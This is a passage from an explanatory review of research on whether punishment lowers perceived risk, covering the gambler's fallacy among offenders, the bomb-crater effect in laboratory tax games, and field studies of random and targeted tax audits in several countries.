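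Researchers can correct for this by comparing people who offend equally often. In the example, habitual drivers who were caught would put the risk at 15 per cent, and those who weren't would put it at 10. Horney and Marshall did something similar with arrest ratios, and the relationship reversed, so selection probably explains the Nebraska pattern. Other surveys are harder to judge, because a count of past offences only roughly measures how committed someone is, and punished people may differ in ways the count misses.

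### The gambler's fallacy

The resetting account assumes that offenders commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random event is less likely just after it has occurred and more likely after a long absence. *Belief revision in quantum decision theory* (2008) gives the example of someone who sees a fair coin land heads three times in a row and thinks the chance of another head is now below 50 per cent, when it is still 50 per cent. A remarkable-looking run of five tails is exactly as likely as tails and heads alternating over five tosses, at about 3.1 per cent, as Behavioral Scientist's *Does the Gambler's Fallacy Appear in Real-World, High-Stakes Decision Making?* points out.

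A drunk driver can make the same mistake with perfectly good arithmetic. If the police catch one trip in ten, and each trip is independent of the others, the chance of being caught on two given trips is 1 per cent. A driver who has just been caught may remember this figure and feel safe. But among 1,000 drivers who each make two trips, the police catch 100 on the first trip, and they catch 10 of those 100 again on the second. His risk is therefore still 10 per cent:

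$$P(\text{caught again} \mid \text{caught once}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1} = 0.1$$

Before the offender sets out on the first trip, his chance of being caught on both trips is 1 per cent. Once he has been caught on the first, that figure no longer applies, because only the second catch is still uncertain.

An offender has no reason to lower his estimate of the risk after being caught, as long as one catch doesn't affect the chance of the next. His estimate should stay the same if he already knows the true risk, and under the Bayesian rule it should rise if he is unsure.

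### Would an arrest trigger it?

Plenty of evidence shows that people commit the gambler's fallacy with coins and roulette wheels. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes work by Croson and Sundali, who used a casino's security video to show that roulette players bet more on a colour after a long run of the other. *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'* found the fallacy in students' choices in all three of its laboratory experiments. Researchers have also used the fallacy to explain why some taxpayers comply less just after an audit.

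However, the fallacy is far from universal. *Belief revision in quantum decision theory* reports that over 18 hours of play at one roulette table in Reno, Nevada, about half of the players showed it and the other half expected the run to continue. The size of the effect also depended on the length of the run, with about 46 per cent of people predicting the same colour again after three in a row and 40 per cent after five.

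The resetting account attributes the drop in perceived risk after punishment to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. A single arrest should have little effect by itself, since it is a run of only one. Escapes come in much longer runs, because the police miss most offences, so someone who commits the fallacy should feel more overdue for an arrest with each escape. An arrest would then relieve that growing fear. But surveys mostly find that people who get away with offences lower their estimates of the risk, so there is little sign of the fear that an arrest is supposed to relieve.

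Offenders whose perceived risk falls after many escapes could still be committing the gambler's fallacy. *Mislearning from Censored Data* argues that people who expect luck to reverse will look for an explanation when it doesn't, and may decide that the underlying chances have changed. A gambler who keeps winning concludes that he must be in a "hot" state. A thief who expected an arrest by now could likewise conclude that he is unusually good at stealing, and lower his estimate of the risk.

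Whether people commit the fallacy also depends on how they see the situation. Research covered in *Belief revision in quantum decision theory* found a strong bias towards the fallacy when a process was obviously random, and the opposite tendency when it was a competition. Offenders may well see avoiding arrest as a competition with the police, in which case an arrest would more naturally suggest that the police are on to them. Earlier studies cited in *Gestalt approach and cognitive fallacies* also found that the fallacy weakens when people regard two events as unrelated, and an offender may see no connection between an arrest last spring and a drive home tonight.

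However, Barron and Leider found that people commit the gambler's fallacy more when they experience outcomes one at a time than when they learn the whole sequence at once. Offenders experience arrests and escapes one at a time, so a questionnaire that describes a driver's record in a paragraph could understate how much real offenders rely on patterns in recent outcomes.

### When a lower estimate is correct

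Being caught sometimes does lower the risk of being caught again. For example, a food inspector might visit each of twelve restaurants once a year, one a month in random order. Each restaurant has about an 8 per cent chance of a visit in January. The restaurant visited that month won't be inspected again until the next year, while any restaurant still unvisited in December is certain to be inspected then. Owners would therefore be right to relax after an inspection, and to think one more likely the longer they have gone without one that year.

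The same is true, less dramatically, whenever an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use. If he makes $m$ visits to one site on randomly chosen dates over $n$ months, the chance of a visit in the first month is $m/n$. The chance in the second month is then

$$\frac{m-1}{n-1} \text{ after a visit} \qquad\qquad \frac{m}{n-1} \text{ after no visit}$$

If an inspector makes three visits in twelve months, the risk of a visit in any given month starts at 25 per cent. After the first month, it falls to 18 per cent if the inspector has come and rises to 27 per cent if he hasn't. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a more strategic version, in which the inspector has a limited number of inspections and the inspected party chooses when to break the rules. That game ends when the inspector catches a violation. In practice, a firm usually stays in business after a fine and has to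 judge what the inspector will do next.

Even a mild suspicion that the police rotate between targets can justify a lower estimate after an arrest. The novice from the earlier examples puts his risk at 30 per cent and should raise it to 36.4 per cent after an arrest if catches are independent. Suppose he also thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the police rotate and will leave him alone for a while. If his arrest was equally likely with or without rotation, it doesn't change that one-in-five chance, and his new estimate for the near future is 80 per cent of 36.4, or about 29 per cent. For the veteran, whose estimate would rise only to 30.7 per cent if catches were independent, a suspicion of just over 2 per cent is enough to cancel the increase. A small fall in perceived risk after punishment is therefore weak evidence of a fallacy unless the researcher also knows how the person thinks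 enforcement works.

This defence is not very convincing for drunk driving. Police patrols don't work through a list of drivers, so catching one doesn't make them less likely to catch him again. They may even watch him more closely afterwards, which would give him reason to raise his estimate of the risk further.

### Do estimates fall after an arrest?

Panel studies are a better test of resetting than one-off questionnaires. Lochner reports in a footnote that he found no evidence of the gambler's fallacy in either the 1997 youth survey or the National Youth Survey. Under the fallacy, thieves who escape arrest should raise their estimates of the risk, and thieves who are arrested should lower theirs. In the 1997 survey, both groups' estimates moved in the opposite direction.

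The result for escapes is firmer than the result for arrests, which is imprecise. His surveys therefore make widespread resetting unlikely, but they do not rule out a small average fall in perceived risk.

Panel studies of people with more police contact found similar results. Arrests raised perceived risk in Anwar and Loughran's study. In Denver, Matsueda and colleagues found that young people with many undetected offences felt safer, rather than overdue to be caught. Pogarsky, Kim and Paternoster found that arrests had little effect on perceived risk and did not lower it.

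Resetting might be too brief for a yearly survey to detect, since a gambler expects their luck to change soon. But in the 2026 *Criminology* article on recency and decay, the increase in perceived risk was largest soon after an arrest, when resetting should have lowered it.

An average increase in perceived risk can hide a minority who reset, just as the Reno roulette players included two groups who bet in opposite ways. If a quarter of arrested people lowered their estimates by 10 points and the rest raised theirs by 12, the average would still rise by 6.5 points, about what Anwar and Loughran found. To identify such a minority, researchers would have to test panel members for the gambler's fallacy before any of them were arrested, then see whose estimates fell after arrest. None of the panel studies described here included such a test.

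The design of the survey probably explains more of the disagreement than the differences between students and serious offenders. Those differences are real, since a student imagining a drive home after a party has less at stake than a teenager facing his third court appearance. But Lochner cites a 1985 study of 300 college students by Paternoster and colleagues, which looked at changes in beliefs and offers some evidence that students' perceived risk rose with formal sanctions and fell with offending. Few students in such samples have ever been arrested, so the study gives only modest support to the suspicion that researchers using one-off surveys mistake selection for resetting.

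### Offending more without feeling safer

Some of the puzzle concerns intentions rather than beliefs, since a person may intend to offend again without thinking the risk has fallen. In one of the three experiments in *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'*, students bet more as their losing streaks grew longer. In the other two, streaks of wins or losses had no effect on how confident students said they were. The paper suggests that the students were chasing their losses because winning had come to matter more to them, and it warns against treating bets as a simple measure of confidence. By the same reasoning, a punished driver who says he would drive drunk again hasn't necessarily lowered his estimate of the risk.

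Criminologists have several explanations for reoffending that don't involve perceived risk. Labelling theory holds that when the justice system treats someone as a criminal, that treatment can change how he behaves later. Lawrence Sherman's defiance theory, which *Defiance Theory & Life Course Explanations Of Persistent Offending* examines, starts from the observation that sanctions affect people differently, and proposes that some people respond by defying the authority that punished them.

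Comparisons of twins help separate the effects of punishment from selection, because twins share a family and much else that might lead to both offending and arrest. Russell Webster's *Does punishment work?* describes a study of British adolescent twins by Ryan Motz and colleagues, in which contact with the justice system was more likely to promote later offending than to deter it. Philly Daily reports similar research that compared arrested twins with their siblings. Barnes told the outlet that an arrest might raise a person's perceived risk or lower it through the gambler's fallacy. The results consistently favoured labelling theory over deterrence.

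If these findings are right, punishment can increase offending, and selection is not the full explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the arrested twin may have been the more active offender. It also concerns behaviour, so it cannot show that anyone's perceived risk fell.

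## Why does compliance drop after an audit in tax experiments?

In laboratory tax games, players often declare less of their income in the round after an audit. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, although some reserve the term for the fall in perceived audit risk that may cause it. Compliance drops at least partly because players mistakenly feel that another audit is unlikely. The evidence that they evade to win back money lost to a fine is weaker.

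### The game

The basic condition in Kasper and Rablen's *Tax compliance after an audit* (2023) is a typical tax experiment. In each of 30 rounds, every player receives between 2,000 and 3,500 units of play money, chooses how much to declare and owes 25 per cent of that amount in tax. Each player then has a 10 per cent chance of an audit, in which the computer finds everything they hid and charges them twice the tax they evaded. At the end, the experimenters pay each player real money for one round drawn at random.

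Hiding 1,000 units saves 250 in tax and costs 500 if there is an audit, for an expected cost of 50. A player who cared only about his average winnings would declare nothing. Many players declare a good deal anyway, perhaps because they dislike risk or cheating.

The players know all these figures, so they learn nothing about their risk from an audit. The standard economic model of tax evasion, which Allingham and Sandmo published in 1972, gives no reason for compliance to fall after an audit. It implies that an honest player won't react, and that a player who has paid a fine will declare slightly more, because the fine leaves him poorer and the model assumes that poorer people take fewer risks.

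Guala and Mittone (2005) and Mittone (2006) found that compliance fell immediately after an audit. *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies* (Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues, 2009) describes this strong decrease as the most robust result of the 60-round experiments. Mittone named it the bomb crater effect after soldiers in the First World War, who are said to have sheltered in fresh craters because they thought another bomb was unlikely to land in the same place.

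An audit can lower compliance in the next round and still raise it over the whole game. Earlier experiments had found that players with more experience of audits complied more, and Mittone found something similar over longer periods. Players who had all their audits in the first 30 rounds evaded less and stayed more compliant for the rest of the game, whereas players who had them all in the last 30 hardly reacted. He called this lasting influence of early audits the "echo effect".

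### Misjudged odds or lost money?

The usual explanation for the drop is the gambler's fallacy, which here means feeling safe from another audit just after having one. The main alternative is loss repair, in which a player who has paid a fine evades more to win the money back. Honest players have no fine to recover, so loss repair gives them no reason to declare less after an audit, but the gambler's fallacy should affect them as much as anyone.

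Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger (2007), in *Misperception of chance and loss repair*, compared the explanations in two experiments in Vienna. In the first, 72 students earned their income by trading assets on a computerised market for 18 periods. Some were audited twice and others five times. With five audits, compliance fell sharply after an audit and then rose slowly over the next three periods. With two, it kept falling for the four periods the researchers could follow. Doubling the fine did not make compliance drop more. After an audit, fined players sold 40 per cent of their assets, compared with 16 per cent for players who weren't fined. They may have been trying to recover the money, but apparently by trading rather than by evading more tax.

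Some players may have doubted that the audits were random, so in the second experiment a player rolled a die in each of 20 periods, and a one or a two meant an audit for everybody. The 50 students declared 63 per cent of their income in periods with an audit and 56 per cent in the period after. The drop was about the same for honest players and evaders, which counts against loss repair as the explanation.

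All the students accepted that the die was fair, and 70 per cent denied that a second audit was less likely just after the first. Yet many said it felt less likely. Players can evidently know the correct odds and still act on a feeling that contradicts them.

Kastlunger and colleagues ran a longer game with 120 business students in Trento, Italy. The game had 60 rounds and nine audits, and evaders who were caught owed the unpaid tax plus a fine of three times that amount. In the condition with randomly spaced audits, honest players reduced their tax payments after 53 per cent of their audits, and evaders after 37 per cent. The researchers took this as evidence that compliance drops because people misjudge the chance of another audit rather than because they want to recover their losses.

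The comparison between honest players and evaders is not entirely fair, because honest players already pay the full tax and can only change by paying less, while an evader who has paid nothing cannot pay less even if he wants to recover the money he lost. The researchers would also need to know how often honest players reduce their payments after a round with no audit, since some players alternate between paying and evading.

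The same study's evidence for loss repair has a similar problem. Among 59 cases in which evaders paid even less tax after an audit, larger fines went with lower payments in the next round (a correlation of −0.47). But the largest fines fell on players who had paid the least tax before the audit. Someone who had paid 20 of the 200 units due could only end up below 20, while someone who had paid 180 could end up anywhere below 180, so the correlation would be negative even if nobody cared about recovering a fine. In the study's main statistical model, larger fines were followed by slightly more compliance.

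Two other conditions began their auditing phase with three audits in a row. In both, the drop disappeared, and players became more likely to pay in full right after an audit. A second experiment with 60 students suggested that two audits in a row were enough to prevent the drop. Kastlunger and colleagues think players who have seen one audit follow another no longer feel safe after the first. This makes sense, but the timing of the audits probably exaggerates the result. In the first experiment, all nine audits fell within 20 rounds, so the rounds just after an audit all came from the period of heavy auditing. The researchers compared them with rounds that included long stretches without audits, when compliance was often lower. In the condition with early audits, for example, payments averaged 144 units in rounds 11 to 20 but only 71 in the last ten rounds.

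In a further condition, audits came every second round until round 18, so players who felt safe just after an audit were right. Many seem to have noticed the pattern, because they paid about 7,960 units in taxes and fines over the game, compared with an average of 9,620 in the other three conditions.

### Players who knew the audit rate

If a poor grasp of the odds causes the drop, players who estimate the audit rate well should not become less compliant after an audit. Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro (2016), in *The Bomb-Crater Effect of Tax Audits*, tested this with 144 students who played 30 rounds in groups of 24. The computer audited six randomly chosen players in every round. The students knew that this number never changed, but not what it was. After each round they learned whether they had been audited and how many of five other players had been. They also guessed the number of audits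 in the whole group, and the player who was right most often won a prize.

A player can estimate the audit rate by averaging all the audits he has seen. If he and the five other players have had 15 audits in ten rounds, out of a possible 60, the average is 25 per cent. Mittone and colleagues measured how far each player's guesses were from a benchmark based on this average. The most accurate quarter of players had an average error of no more than 5.2 percentage points, and the researchers treated them as Bayesian.

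Players evaded about 57 units more in the round after their own audit, out of 400 units of tax due. Among the quarter of players whose guesses about the number of audits were most accurate, the increase was 66 units, even though these players updated their guesses in the right direction. They raised their guesses by about a quarter of an audit after their own audit and by about the same amount for each audit of another player. The estimated effect of each audit of another player was about 11 units less evasion, but it was imprecise and not statistically significant.

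Mittone and colleagues conclude that misjudged odds cannot fully explain the drop. They suggest that players calculate when guessing the number of audits but follow their emotions when deciding how much tax to pay, and that only players' own audits arouse those emotions.

However, the players were guessing the number of audits in the whole group, not their own risk. A player may know that the computer audits six players out of 24 and still feel sure that he won't be one of the next six. This is the gambler's fallacy, and it would not show up in his guess. The researchers chose the question to keep players from focusing on their own audits, so the study cannot rule out a fall in perceived personal risk. It does show that compliance can drop even when players estimate the audit rate well.

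The experiment gives little support to the loss-repair explanation. Once the researchers controlled for stable differences between players, the size of the last fine had only a weak effect on evasion in the whole sample and no significant effect among either the accurate or the inaccurate players. The effect of the audit itself remained large.

### Asking players about their own risk

In every round, Kasper and Rablen asked 273 participants in Vienna to estimate their own chance of an audit. Participants answered with a range, such as 8 to 12 per cent. They could earn more by giving a narrow range, but only if it contained the true value.

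The researchers randomly assigned players to one of three conditions. In the first, players knew that the audit rate was 10 per cent, and the screen reminded them of it in every round. In the second, the rate was 11 per cent, but players knew only that it was constant and between 5 and 15 per cent. Audits in both conditions were exogenous, meaning that a player's declaration did not affect the chance of being audited. In the third, audits were endogenous, and the computer audited the 10 per cent of players who had declared the least. Everyone received the same income in a given round, so these were also the least compliant players.

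The table shows the changes in the round after an audit, in percentage points, compared with each player's average change from one round to the next.

| Condition | Compliance | Perceived audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits, known rate | −13.2 | −4.3 |
| Random audits, uncertain rate | −2.8 (n.s.) | −2.2 |
| Audits of the lowest reporters | +19.2 | −5.2 |

(n.s. = not statistically distinguishable from zero)

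The first row is the best evidence that a mistaken belief contributes to the drop in compliance. Players could see the true audit rate and could earn money by stating it, but their perceived risk still fell after an audit. Larger falls in perceived risk also tended to accompany larger falls in compliance.

In the second condition, a player can learn a little from an audit. If every rate from 5 to 15 per cent is equally likely at the start, the Bayesian rule raises his estimate from 10 to about 10.8 per cent after an audit in the first round. Perceived risk fell instead, but by 2.1 points less than in the first condition. Learning would produce a difference in this direction, but one less than half as large. Players may have read too much into a single audit, or the fallacy may be weaker when people don't know the exact odds. Uncertainty about the audit rate also removed most of the drop in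 compliance.

In the third condition, audited players learned that they had declared less than most of the others. They then raised their estimate of the others' average compliance by 4.8 points and declared much more themselves. Their perceived risk fell too, but this time they had good reason to feel safer, because declaring more made another audit less likely.

The increase of 19.2 points probably overstates the effect of these audits. The computer picked players for audit in rounds when they had declared unusually little, so part of the rise is probably regression to the mean. Subtracting each player's average change doesn't remove it. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm found that players in the less compliant half raised their declarations by about 17 points in the next round without any audit. The audit risk in their game changed from round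 to round, which may have made declarations more erratic, so the figure can't be applied directly here. But it is close enough to 19.2 that the true effect of auditing the lowest reporters is very uncertain.

### Ceilings and floors

Players can declare no less than zero and no more than their full income. Kasper and Rablen argue that these limits, which they call censoring, make audits look worse for compliance than they are. They cite a review of similar experiments in which players declared either everything or nothing in about 65 per cent of decisions.

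Suppose an audit makes one player want to declare 20 percentage points more of her income and another want to declare 20 points less. On average, the amount they want to declare doesn't change. But the first player already declares everything and can't go above 100 per cent, while the second drops from 60 to 40, so the experimenter records an average fall of 10 points. There is also a lower limit, which affects players who weren't audited. A player who already declares nothing might want to declare even less after escaping another audit, but he can't. Compliance among unaudited players therefore falls less than it otherwise would, which makes audited players seem less compliant by comparison.

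To correct for this, Kasper and Rablen left out rounds that followed either an audited round in which the player had declared everything or an unaudited round in which he had declared nothing. This changed the effect of an audit on compliance from −13.2 to +7.3 points when the audit rate was known, and from −2.8 to +13.8 points when it was uncertain. The correction made no significant difference when the computer audited the lowest reporters, since none of them had declared everything and players seldom declared nothing. Kasper and Rablen suggest that censoring may matter even more than misjudged odds.

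The correction can produce a positive effect where none exists. If a player ignores audits and tosses a coin each round to decide whether to declare everything or nothing, the correction removes the audited rounds in which he declared everything. In the audited rounds that remain, he declared nothing, so his next declaration rises by 50 points on average. The correction keeps unaudited rounds only if he declared everything, so his next declaration after those falls by 50 points on average. With an audit rate of 10 per cent, the corrected measure would wrongly show that audits raise his compliance by about 90 points. Real players are less erratic, but the bias always works in the same direction.

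The uncorrected figure is easier to interpret. Since the audits were random, an average drop of 13.2 points means that some players declared less because of them. The ceiling can't account for this, because it could hide part of an increase but not turn it into a fall. It may have hidden a greater wish to comply among other players, though, so the average player's wish to comply may have fallen by less than 13.2 points, or not at all.

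Perceived risk still fell by 2.6 points in the reduced sample, compared with 4.3 in the full one. Censoring therefore does not fully account for the mistaken belief, even if the size of the belief's effect on compliance is in doubt.

### Changes that happen without an audit

Kasper and Alm (2021), in *Does the “bomb crater” effect really exist?*, question whether audits cause the drop. In their experiment, players found fully honest in an audit complied much less in the next round, while audited players who had hidden everything complied more. Unaudited players changed their declarations in much the same way. Kasper and Alm found no bomb-crater effect and recommend that experimenters always compare audited players with an unaudited control group.

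In their experiment on audit effectiveness, these ordinary swings were large. Of the 75 players who declared everything in the first round, 26 were audited and 49 were not. Compliance fell by 21 per cent among the audited players and 24 per cent among the others. Among players who began by declaring nothing, it rose by 32 per cent after an audit and 36 per cent without one.

These swings matter most for tests that compare honest players with evaders. In the Trento game, many honest players might have paid less after an audit anyway, and many evaders might have paid more. The ordinary rise among evaders would then hide any loss repair, meaning extra evasion by those who wanted their money back. The swings cannot easily explain an average drop across all players when audits are random, since the falls among honest players should roughly cancel the rises among evaders. The control group is therefore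 essential for comparing types of player, but less so for the overall result in Kasper and Rablen's first condition.

The effectiveness experiment also varied the share of hidden income that an audit found, which is fixed at 100 per cent in most tax games. The share ranged from 30 to 100 per cent, and audit rates ranged from 18 to 70 per cent. Each of the 333 players made 28 declarations, and before each one they knew the audit rate and the share an audit would find.

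On average, compliance didn't change after an audit. A fully effective audit raised it by about 4 points in the next round, compared with players who weren't audited. Kasper and Alm estimate that an audit that found nothing would lower it by about 5 points, though this estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The least effective audits in the experiment still found 30 per cent of hidden income, and for those the same estimates imply a fall of only about 2 points. The responses lasted one round and were strongest among players who had been relatively compliant.

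A real taxpayer whose evasion goes undetected in an audit learns that the tax office can miss things. The players could not learn this from an audit, because they already knew how effective it was and the next round displayed its own audit rate and effectiveness on the screen. Kasper and Alm suggest that a thorough audit comes to mind more easily and so makes another one seem more likely. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not ask players to estimate the chance of another audit.

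Compliance did not drop on average after an audit in this game, but this need not contradict the drop in others. Nearly half of all declarations led to an audit, so players often had two in a row. If consecutive audits destroy the feeling of safety, as Kastlunger and colleagues believe, the drop should be weak in this game and strong in one with an audit rate of 10 per cent.

### How much of the drop is belief?

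By a rough calculation, a fall in perceived risk might explain less than a third of the drop in compliance in Kasper and Rablen's first condition. In the effectiveness experiment, compliance rose by about 0.9 points for each one-point increase in the risk of detection. If players respond to perceived risk in the same way, the 4.3-point fall in perceived risk in the first condition would lower compliance by about 4 points, but the measured drop was 13.2 points. With an uncertain audit rate, the same calculation predicts a 2-point drop in compliance, close to the measured 2.8.

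The estimate for the first condition could easily be too low. Kasper and Alm's game had detection risks of 18 to 49 per cent, and players may be more sensitive to changes near 10 per cent. Players trying to win money for accuracy may also report the figure on the screen rather than how safe they feel. The Viennese students who knew the odds but felt safer anyway would have answered this way. Belief is still the best-supported part of the explanation, because it is the only part that researchers have measured directly and found to change.

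The experiments give little support to explanations based on motives. The best test of loss repair is Maciejovsky and colleagues' first experiment, in which fines varied randomly and doubling the fine did not increase the drop. Honest players might also resent an audit and become less willing to pay. Kasper and Alm found no sign of this, since honest players reduced their compliance no more after an audit than without one, but only a few dozen players were honest up to their first audit. Mittone and colleagues propose an emotional reaction unrelated to fines or resentment. This remains possible, but none of these experiments measured emotions.

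Measurement problems explain much of the contrast between honest players and evaders, and perhaps most of the positive effects in Kasper and Rablen's corrected results and in their endogenous-audit condition. They don't explain the average drop after random audits. To separate belief from motive, experimenters could cancel the fine for a random half of the evaders they catch, then ask all the players about their own risk in the next round. If loss repair matters, the evaders who paid the fine would evade more than those who didn't have to, even when both groups perceived the same risk. Unlike these experimenters, tax authorities usually choose whom to audit and seldom tell taxpayers the odds, so real taxpayers can learn much more from an audit.

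## What do real tax audits do to later reporting?

Real taxpayers usually report more income or claim fewer deductions after an audit, whereas players in tax games often comply less. Kasper and Rablen list ten field studies that found higher compliance on average after an audit and two that found no change. Higher perceived sanction risk is only one possible explanation for the increase. An audit can also correct a taxpayer's understanding of the rules, and it gives the tax office better information about the taxpayer's income.

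### Why random audits matter

Tax authorities choose most of the people they audit because something about them looks suspicious. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) reports that in the United Kingdom, targeted audits each year reached about 2.8 per cent of people who filed tax returns, while random audits reached only 0.04 per cent.

When tax authorities target low reports, it is hard to tell what an audit changed, because unusually low reports tend to rise the next year anyway. This regression to the mean probably also inflates the effect of auditing the lowest reporters in tax games. If a plumber who normally earns 30,000 pounds honestly reports 18,000 in a bad year, the low figure may prompt an audit, but he would have reported 30,000 again the next year without one. Comparing him with unaudited plumbers doesn't solve the problem unless they had an equally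 bad year.

Random selection makes the people selected for audit and those not selected alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the audits. The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), audited only about two-thirds of the people it had selected, mainly because its staff were too busy. It also audited about 2 per cent of the comparison group. Advani and colleagues therefore compared everyone selected with people who could have been selected but were not, and scaled up the difference to estimate the effect of an actual audit. For example, if selection raised later tax by 100 pounds on average and raised the share of people audited by 67 percentage points, an actual audit raised later tax by about 150 pounds.

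### How large is the effect, and how long does it last?

Five studies of random audits provide the main evidence on individuals and firms. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) reports a field experiment with individual taxpayers in Denmark. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) uses audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) between 2006 and 2009. The British study covers more than 53,000 people selected between 1998/99 and 2008/09.

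The other two studies are Norwegian. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (Hebous, Jia and colleagues, 2020) examines audits of a single item on the personal tax return, a box for "other deductions" such as home-office expenses. *Hard versus Soft Intervention* (Lange, 2026) examines on-site audits of 1,974 firms in labour-intensive industries.

| Study | Change in reporting | Duration |
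|---|---|---|
| Kleven and colleagues, Denmark | Higher self-reported income | One year studied |
| DeBacker and colleagues, United States | Self-employment income up 7.5%, wages up 0.4%, over three years | Short-lived for income that nobody else reports |
| Advani and colleagues, United Kingdom | 1,230 pounds more tax over five years | At least five years, near zero by the eighth |
| Hebous and colleagues, Norway | Deductions down 12% among people found in error | Down 5% in the fifth year |
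| Lange, Norwegian firms | Payroll tax up 13.2% in the year of the audit | Still higher two years later |

The American percentages come from a literature review in an Italian study, *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*. Wages and self-employment income differ because employers report wages directly to the tax office, so employees have little chance to hide them and little to correct after an audit. Audits in Denmark likewise raised the income that people reported themselves but not the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported for them.

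The British study has the fullest revenue figures. Auditors found that 36 per cent of the taxpayers had paid too little, by an average of 2,314 pounds, so the average audit uncovered 826 pounds. The extra tax declared over the next five years was about one and a half times that amount. In the journal version, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60 to 65 per cent of the revenue from an audit to changes in later reporting. A tax office that counted only the money its auditors found would therefore greatly underestimate the revenue from audits.

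The increase peaked two years after the audited tax year. The average audit ended 14 months after the taxpayer had filed the return. Most people had therefore filed at least one more return before they knew the result, so the delay doesn't mean that they were slow to learn.

All these studies measure what people report, not whether they comply. Advani and colleagues couldn't check the later returns because HMRC re-audited too few people. A rise in reported tax across a random sample is good evidence of better compliance, but it cannot show how much evasion remained.

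Lange's study also included 8,000 randomly chosen firms that received an electronic letter instead of an audit. The letter listed seven reporting duties, such as documenting salary expenses and keeping a staff register. Payroll tax rose by 1.82 per cent among these firms, about a seventh of the increase after an audit. Lange notes that 14 per cent of the firms never opened the letter. If the letter had no effect on those firms, payroll tax rose by about 2.1 per cent among the rest. The letters cost almost nothing to send, whereas an audit took three to five days and cost 12,740 kroner on average.

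American corporations seem to respond differently. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) found that companies gradually became more aggressive in avoiding tax for a few years after an audit, then much less aggressive. If the IRS tends to audit companies in unusually aggressive years, regression to the mean should make them less aggressive afterwards, so it cannot explain the initial rise. The researchers consider the pattern consistent with strategic behaviour and with Bayesian updating about the risk of an audit. A company that knows the IRS seldom returns soon would have good reason to take more risks for a while.

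### Do honest taxpayers declare less afterwards?

Gemmell and Ratto (2012) compared the outcomes of British random audits from 2000. Taxpayers found noncompliant later declared more than unaudited taxpayers, while those found compliant declared less. If the second result is right, auditing honest people reduces their later reporting, perhaps because they resent the intrusion or conclude that the tax office won't audit them again.

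However, although taxpayers were chosen for audit at random, they did not fall into the compliant and noncompliant groups at random. Gemmell and Ratto compared each of these groups with all unaudited taxpayers, who included both honest people and evaders. This comparison can show an effect even when audits have none. Suppose that 60 of every 100 taxpayers are compliant and that, with or without an audit, their reported tax stays the same over the next year, while the other 40 report 10 per cent more because their businesses are expanding. If both groups start with the same average tax, reported tax in the unaudited group grows by 4 per cent. Audits then seem to have lowered growth in the compliant taxpayers' reported tax by 4 percentage points and raised it for the noncompliant ones by 6.

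Differences of this kind occur in practice. In the Norwegian deduction audits, the compliant taxpayers were 52 years old on average, compared with 43 for the noncompliant ones, and had nearly 40 per cent more gross income.

Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, tried to correct the problem by finding a separate comparison group for each audit outcome. They matched 2,453 self-employed Americans whom the IRS had audited in the ordinary way with unaudited taxpayers who had similar incomes, profits and official risk scores. Taxpayers who had to pay more tax after the audit reported 64 per cent more income than their matches in the next year, and 44 per cent more after three years. Those who didn't have to pay more reported 15 per cent less than their matches in the next year, and 21 per cent less after three years.

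Matching improves the comparison, but nobody knows what an audit would have found for the unaudited matches. Two builders may file identical returns showing a poor year, one because business is bad and the other because he is hiding cash. If the IRS audits and clears the first, and the second serves as his match, any later difference in their reporting may come from their businesses or their honesty rather than from the audit.

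Advani and colleagues avoided this problem in the random British audits by comparing people whom HMRC had already audited and found compliant with people whom it would later audit and also find compliant. Both groups' audit results are known, and only the timing differs. Compliant taxpayers showed no response. Four years later, those with errors were still 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to report more tax than they had in the year before the audit. The data extend those that Gemmell and Ratto used, so the change of comparison group may well explain why the results differ.

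The null result is limited because, for this test, Advani and colleagues recorded only whether a person's tax had gone up, not by how much. They did so because the groups were small and a few very large tax bills could have distorted an average. But if some people whose tax was already falling cut it further after an audit, this measure would not show it. The result therefore makes a general decline among compliant taxpayers unlikely, but the average amount could still have fallen.

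Hebous and colleagues also found no change among compliant taxpayers. This null result is less informative than the British one because some of these taxpayers had already supplied all their documents and may never have known about the audit.

The American result could still be correct for targeted audits, because a larger share of the people they find compliant are evaders the auditors missed. Suppose auditors miss three evaders in ten. If they audit 100 people at random and 40 are evaders, they clear 60 honest people and 12 evaders, so 17 per cent of those cleared are evaders. If they target 100 suspicious people and 80 are evaders, they clear 20 honest people and 24 evaders. More than half of those cleared have then learned that an audit can miss their evasion, which gives them good reason to lower their estimate of the risk.

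Another version of the Italian study, *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits*, also examined targeted audits. It reports that compliance didn't increase when the authority assessed no additional income, but not that it fell. The evidence therefore suggests that random audits have no effect on compliant taxpayers. It is still unclear whether targeted audits that lead to no additional assessment cause some people to declare less, and those people are not necessarily honest.

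### What does an audit by post teach?

An audit can be a long interview about someone's whole business or a letter asking for one receipt. In the 1990s the IRS conducted more than 80 per cent of its audits of individuals in person, but by 2023 it conducted about 85 per cent by post. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) quotes average costs to the IRS of 6,418 dollars for an audit in person and 564 dollars for one by post.

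Beer and colleagues compared the two types among self-employed Americans, using about 3,000 in-person audits, 14,000 audits by post and 360,000 unaudited taxpayers for tax year 2014. The audits were ordinary rather than random, so the researchers reweighted the unaudited group to resemble the audited one on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's own risk score. They also separated audits that began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return from those that began after.

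| Type of audit | Began before the next return | Began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported tax up 42% over two years | Up 21% |
| By post | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Up 26% |

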